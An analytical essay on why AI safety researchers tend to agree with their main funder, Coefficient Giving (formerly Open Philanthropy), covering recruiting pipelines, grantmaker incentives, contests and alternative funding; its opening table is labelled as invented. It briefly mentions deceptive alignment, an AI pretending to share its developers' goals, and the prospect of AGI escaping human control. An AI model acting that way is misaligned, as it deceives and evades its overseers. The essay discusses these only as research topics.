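The brackets stand for self-selection, gatekeeping, belief formation and funder adjustment, in that order. E, A and P cancel out, so the four brackets always add up to the whole gap.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe two imaginary fields with the same gap.

| Average agreement (invented) | Early agreement | Late agreement |
|---|---|---|
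| Outsiders (O) | 40 | 40 |
| Entrants at the start (E) | 62 | 46 |
| Accepted entrants at the start (A) | 70 | 50 |
| The same people in private, before applying (P) | 78 | 66 |
| The same people as grantees (S) | 80 | 80 |

In the field with early agreement, self-selection accounts for 22 points of the gap, gatekeeping for 8, belief formation for 8 and adjustment to the funder for only 2, so the usual answer to the critic would be nearly right. In the field with late agreement, self-selection accounts for 6 points, gatekeeping for 4, belief formation for 16 and adjustment to the funder for 14, so more than a third of the gap appears only when people deal with the funder. A survey of grantees alone would give an average of 80 in both fields. Surveying outsiders as well would show the 40-point gap, but not how much each part contributes to it.

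Asking grantees what they used to think can't reliably show whether they agreed with funders before their first grant. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, and someone who had changed her views to win a grant would have a reason to say she had always held them. Surveys that began before people's first course would avoid both problems, if the last one before they applied for money was anonymous.

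Even with all five averages, the parts could be misleading. Suppose two students both start at 50. A course moves one to 80 and leaves the other at 50, and the funder then supports only the first. The average change among grantees is 30 points, although the course moved the two students by an average of 15. Some of the apparent persuasion comes from the funder choosing the student whose score rose.

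The outsiders have funders too, so they aren't a neutral baseline either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, a computer scientist funded by a company may play down her worries about AI, and part of the difference between her stated views and a grantee's would come from her funder.

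### Evidence that the agreement came first

The median respondent to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey first met effective altruism or related ideas at 20, an age at which few people have applied for a research grant. Most people who entered AI safety after taking BlueDot's 2022 course had planned to do so before it began, and the course appears to have recruited only 20 of the 123 participants who later worked in the field. These figures don't come from surveys of grantees, but they make it likely that many grantees were worried about AI well before they first applied for funding.

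A grant can change what someone does without first changing what he thinks, as in the case of Marius Hobbhahn, which Bergal recounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone gave him *Superintelligence* in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, paid him to do safety research on the side.

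Hobbhahn already wanted to do the work, but he worried about whether it was financially responsible and what it would mean for a stable career. With a grant, he says, "there was no excuse anymore". The grant also encouraged him, because someone thought he was good enough to bet money on. He doesn't credit the grant with convincing him of the danger, and gives more of that credit to people he looked up to, who were already considering AI safety and nudged him towards it.

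Hobbhahn feared AI before his first grant, but he settled on his research agenda after it, during MATS, a fellowship that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. He paused his doctorate and joined the fellowship in early 2023. He concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, and he thought nobody was building tests for it. He also used the fellowship to find colleagues, and then founded Apollo Research with philanthropic money.

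The 2022 workshop that persuaded Aric Floyd that AI safety was important also left him less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to pursue it. A questionnaire with a single item on "agreement" would not have recorded both changes.

Accounts like these are better evidence about when researchers came to agree with funders than about whether they were pressured to agree. A book and a degree support Hobbhahn's dates. But Bergal, who gives out grants, picked people whose work she thinks is valuable and asked them what had helped. A researcher who had changed her opinions to please a funder would be unlikely to tell one of its staff, and might not realize she had done so.

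### Who paid for the earlier agreement

Coefficient Giving pays for much of the recruiting that happens before people apply for grants. Bergal's capacity-building team there gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team's recipients include BlueDot Impact, MATS, Constellation, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and many university groups. Ines, the invented student from Porto, could go from her first video to her first grant application mostly through these organizations. In the funder's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents credited something the team was funding.

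80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says Coefficient Giving spent over $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient gave the 2025 figure privately to the writer, a former employee, and had not published it by August 2026. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028.

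The capacity-building team makes up a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking staff. Probably about a third of Coefficient's AI funding goes to recruiting and training, but outsiders can't determine the exact share because the team's budget also covers some work on other catastrophic risks.

In the early years, Coefficient Giving's money went mainly to training programmes and young research centres because the field was so small, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in the Coefficient Giving letter. Its first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000, in 2019. The programme was then a side project of some students around Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. Without a funder willing to wait for results, some of today's researchers might never have found a mentor.

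80,000 Hours depends heavily on the same donor. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, it had received about £45 million by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, had given between £1 million and £2 million. A list of awards from Open Philanthropy contains 13 grants to 80,000 Hours up to 2025, totaling about $39.4 million. At the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for one of them, that is roughly £31 million, or about two thirds of the £45 million.

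Four of the 13 grants were for marketing and totaled $10.6 million. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (October 2023)* describes the aim of one of them, a $2.4 million grant, as "growing and empowering the community" of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and Coefficient's largest source of money.

A student might have seen one of these advertisements in 2023, read the website, joined a group and applied for a grant in 2026. She could truthfully say that she had agreed with the funder for three years. Nobody at the foundation would have pressed her to say anything, and most of the people who introduced her to the subject would have believed what they told her. But without the foundation's money, she might not have heard their arguments.

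If a foundation finds groups that already share its view and makes them larger, the field comes to agree with the foundation more, even if each group and each member would have held that view anyway. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, and Coefficient's donations to it began in 2017, so the organisation agreed with its funder before the first grant. The grants then helped it reach far more people.

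This mechanism has limits. The BlueDot results suggest that much of the funder's money reaches people who would have worried about AI anyway. The funder also supports Probably Good, which doesn't put AI first. And if the arguments for AI risk are sound, a foundation that spreads them is informing people, as a cancer charity does when it advertises symptoms. The source of the money doesn't show whether the belief is true. But because the funder helped decide who would be in the field, a poll in which most of the field shares its fear is weak independent evidence that the fear is justified.

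How well recruits understand the arguments matters too. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, raises the worry that some people leave outreach events confused but believing the conclusions anyway. The post also concedes that people may be able to do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters. If a recruit holds a belief mainly because the people around her do, she already agrees with the funder when she applies for a grant, but she has few reasons of her own to keep the belief if those people or the funder later change their minds.

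### Grantmakers who came the same way

Foundations hire people from the field, and those people bring their views with them. Many explanations of the agreement between funders and grantees instead assume that the foundation's position is fixed and that grantees move towards it.

A MATS fellow may agree with the person who reads her application because they attended the same sort of reading group five years apart. Max Nadeau went from the Harvard safety group to an internship at Redwood Research, where he got to know Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She had offered him a job by the time he graduated. Catherine Brewer argued about AI with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group, did two fellowships and applied to Open Philanthropy as she was finishing her degree. Julian Hazell received a career grant from Open Philanthropy and later made grants for it.

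Fellows who had the same training as grantmakers have less need to adjust their views to win funding, because they already use the same vocabulary and expect the same dangers. This shared training also leaves the foundation with few people who know from experience why a capable researcher might find the whole case for AI risk unconvincing.

The funder's position can also change. Berger spent most of his career there on global health and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down. In March 2026 he wrote that people who had predicted AGI would arrive soon had been much more accurate than he had. If grantees also began to expect AGI sooner in those months, they might have been following their funder or responding to the same new models.

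### What people tell a grantmaker

Grantmakers report that applicants adjust what they say. According to 80,000 Hours, applicants may exaggerate or give insincere compliments, and some go to great lengths to follow a suggestion that the grantmaker hardly cares about. One grantmaker finds it hard to believe positive feedback because it may only reflect "my position of power". Grantmakers therefore check an applicant's claims with former colleagues and neutral experts.

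This is the best direct evidence that people adjust to funders, because it comes from those who read the applications and would rather receive honest ones. But it concerns what applicants say while money is at stake, and an applicant who exaggerates her enthusiasm for a grantmaker's favourite project may not change her opinions. It also doesn't show how often this happens.

Funders can also change people's work without changing their opinions. Their staff may fund only part of a group's work, set milestones for further money, or devise a project and then look for someone to run it. Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship. The institute had already considered this, but his advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead. Another grantmaker flew abroad to talk a researcher out of a corporate job and into helping run an AI safety organisation.

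In his letter, Berger warns Coefficient Giving against thinking it has all the answers and slotting grantees into its plans "almost like subcontractors". He prefers to leave room for what grantees know about their own areas. But he also wants staff to take more responsibility for whole problems, which will give them more occasions to decide what a grantee should do.

Fear of losing funding can keep researchers from criticizing their field even when no funder has threatened them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, published a critique of the field's methods in 2021. Cremer wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process. One disagreement was over whether effective altruist funders would refuse to support them and their institutions. The episode shows that people in the field took this possibility seriously enough to argue about it, though not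 that any funder meant to punish them. A survey or a list of publications wouldn't identify researchers who kept quiet for this reason.

### One epistemic community

Pressure from funders plays a small part in the explanation of agreement given by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one community that builds its membership and produces knowledge through the same activities.

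Ahmed and colleagues examine four places where this happens. Career advisers and web forums recruit people and introduce them to one another. Forecasters estimate when dangerous AI might arrive. Researchers write papers on how to make such systems safe, many of which circulate on the community's own forums. Organisers of prize competitions pay newcomers and established researchers to work on problems the community has chosen. Each activity supports the others. For instance, a forecast of early AGI gives an adviser a reason to recommend a career change, and the person who changes career may go on to write papers or enter a contest.

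Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group and decides on a career in AI risk. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. She then notices that the community that influenced her main decisions is also shaping what the industry and the government think about AI. No foundation asks for her opinion at any stage, though foundations may have paid for the campus group. Ahmed and colleagues also stress the FTX Future Fund's 2022 grants, which paid for many organisations and projects that spread the community's ideas.

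A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes the study as an ethnography of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the paper, the study found a close-knit network with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone relies on the same ideas and so shares the same blind spots. The paper recommends that researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge the results. These practices would help people judge whether the community is right, but would not explain why its members agree.

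Ethnography is well suited to studying how a community maintains its ideas, but it can't show how many members changed their minds after joining, which would require measuring the same people over time. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to leave out parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers, so they have no baseline. Climate scientists also share values, jargon and methods and depend on a few large funders, so an "epistemic community" in this sense may well have correct views.

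Their account weakens the conclusion that people draw from agreement that predates a first grant. If advisers, forums and contests all present the same view, a newcomer may agree with the funder long before she applies, and each new source may seem to confirm the last. She could count a blog post, a forecast and a prize-winning essay as three independent opinions, even though their writers all learned about AI from the same few books.

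### Contests, critics and other money

Defenders of the funders can point out that the funders have paid people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on either how likely AGI was to be developed by 2043 or how likely an AGI developed by 2070 was to cause an existential catastrophe by escaping human control. A panel of Open Philanthropy staff judged the essays by how much they informed the panel's thinking.

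Several winners thought the danger smaller or more distant than many people in the field did. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for arguing from interest rates that investors weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for criticizing a comparison with human evolution that some people use to predict a sudden loss of control. David Wheaton won a smaller prize for arguing that deceptive alignment was less than 1% likely by default.

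Open Philanthropy would not have given these people money if it had wanted only agreement. But a prize doesn't show whether grantees feel free to disagree, because a winner who goes back to another job risks nothing by criticising the funder. Open Philanthropy also chose the questions and the judges, and a serious entry required knowing the community's arguments well. The prize money was also small compared with the funder's other spending. The two grants for marketing 80,000 Hours that it dated to 2023 came to $4.9 million, more than 20 times as much. A better test would be whether people who think the risk is small can get support for several years.

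People inside the networks also criticise funders when no prize is on offer. One reader commented under Bergal's post that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of the network's recruiting, then recruiting has probably done more harm than good. Bergal, who was defending her team's entire purpose, answered that by the same reasoning recruiting would also deserve credit for the whole movement against catastrophic risks, and that the world would be worse off without it.

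Open criticism shows that people can disagree with funders, but not how many hide their disagreement. The critics may be unusually secure or have other sources of income. Grantees do risk losing funding, since funders can change direction for their own reasons. 80,000 Hours mentions that Good Ventures stopped funding some of the causes Coefficient had supported, even though the two had worked together for years. Comparing how often people criticise Coefficient while it funds them and after it stops would give better evidence than any list of critical posts.

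Other sources of money would make it easier to disagree with funders. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post based on one writer's database of grants and other events up to June 2026, claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It lists $159 million for the British institute that tests AI models, $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency, and smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the United States. The five largest government sources it names total about $309 million, out of $764 million in grants since the field began.

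But the writer counts only grants that could be listed individually, and these total about $335 million across all funders from 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient alone spent more than that in 2025, if 80,000 Hours' figure is right. Governments have become major funders, but the claim that they have overtaken philanthropy probably comes from incomplete records. 80,000 Hours also cites another writer's estimate that Coefficient provided well over half of the field's philanthropic money through 2024.

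Government money isn't always independent of the network either. According to 80,000 Hours, many of the people governments hired for their new AI safety institutes had gained their experience in fellowships and research programmes that philanthropists paid for. A former MATS fellow may review a researcher's application to one of these institutes. Once hired, though, she can disagree with Coefficient without risking her salary.

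80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once the companies are listed on the stock market. If even a small part of that went to AI safety, Coefficient would no longer be the dominant funder. Researchers would also have a new reason to be careful what they say about the companies whose shares paid for their grants.

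### Academics who answer an open call

Academics who reached AI safety through an ordinary doctorate would make a useful comparison. Suppose a machine learning professor has never joined a reading group, spoken to 80,000 Hours or posted on LessWrong. She answers a call for proposals and wins a grant. The funder has chosen her and now pays her, but people in the recruiting networks have had little chance to persuade her.

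Coefficient Giving has probably created a fair number of such grantees. In early 2025 it published a detailed call for technical research, and its giving in that area rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. That is enough grantees for a survey comparing those who came through the network with those who didn't, but nobody has published one.

Existing surveys suggest the professor would start out less worried. In Field's survey, academics were more sceptical of catastrophic risk than the few safety researchers were, and hardly any of the AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named extinction as their main worry. But academics who answer a call for safety research are not typical of their departments. Some will have applied because they were already worried about AI, and others because they had an idea that fitted the call and needed money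 for their laboratory.

If academics who won grants through the open call feared AI as much as former MATS fellows do, self-selection and the funder's choices would be enough to produce agreement, and the reading groups and fellowships would look less important. If the academics were much less afraid but worked on the same topics, the reading groups and fellowships would be the more likely source of the fellows' fear. If academics adjusted what they said to suit the funder, they would sound more worried in their reports to the funder than in an anonymous survey, and those whose grants had ended would sound less worried than before.

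The survey would also need to include applicants the funder turned down. Otherwise, a difference between academics and fellows could come from the funder using different criteria for each group. For example, the funder might ask a young fellow to show that she cares about catastrophic risk but ask a professor only for a good experiment.

The spread of one method hints at what such a survey might find. Researchers worried about AI safety did early work on training AI systems with human feedback, and companies later adopted the method as a standard way to make chatbots useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of the newer papers probably came from people who do not fear extinction from AI, which suggests that a research agenda can spread to people who share none of the beliefs that first motivated it.

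### Risk, timing, strategy and agenda

Most people probably agree with funders about AI risk before their first grant. Hobbhahn had read *Superintelligence* seven years earlier, and most of BlueDot's future researchers had chosen the field before they took the course. Selection then seems to increase the level of agreement, since the applicants whom MATS mentors picked had higher risk-ranking scores. A funder who wants researchers worried about AI risk therefore has little need to pressure anyone. But the longer Coefficient pays for advertising, campus groups and courses, the more newcomers will have met the idea through something it funded, and the weaker the evidence will be that they reached their early conviction independently.

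Views about when AGI will arrive change too often for the first grant to be a natural dividing line. 80,000 Hours pushed back its expected date in January 2026, two months before Berger wrote that his own expectations had been too slow. The advising service and its main funder were revising in opposite directions, which counts against grantees simply repeating their funder's latest forecast. They may also have been converging, since 80,000 Hours had started with the earlier date. Testing whether grantees follow a funder would require recording both forecasts every few months to see which tends to change first.

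Grantees have less to agree with on strategy. Berger says that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds work that looks useful in many possible futures. One grantee may want international rules while another wants better training methods, and both can agree with part of the portfolio. Coefficient still decides which strategies can employ people full time. Someone who favours an approach it won't fund may take another job, and surveys of grantees would then leave her out.

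Funders probably have the most influence over research agendas. A researcher can move from an unfunded topic to one listed in a call for proposals without changing her mind about anything. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes such a move away from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, and attributes it partly to donors who no longer found abstract theory convincing. Researchers may have lost interest for the same reason as the donors, because large language models provided real systems to experiment on.

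Grants alone don't easily explain why researchers chose interpretability. The same writer found far more papers on it than the roughly $1 million in listed grants would predict. That sum surely understates the funding, because it omits much of the support that came through fellowships and company salaries. Still, the mismatch suggests that researchers followed mentors and employers as well as foundations. Neel Nanda, for example, came to interpretability through his job at Anthropic.
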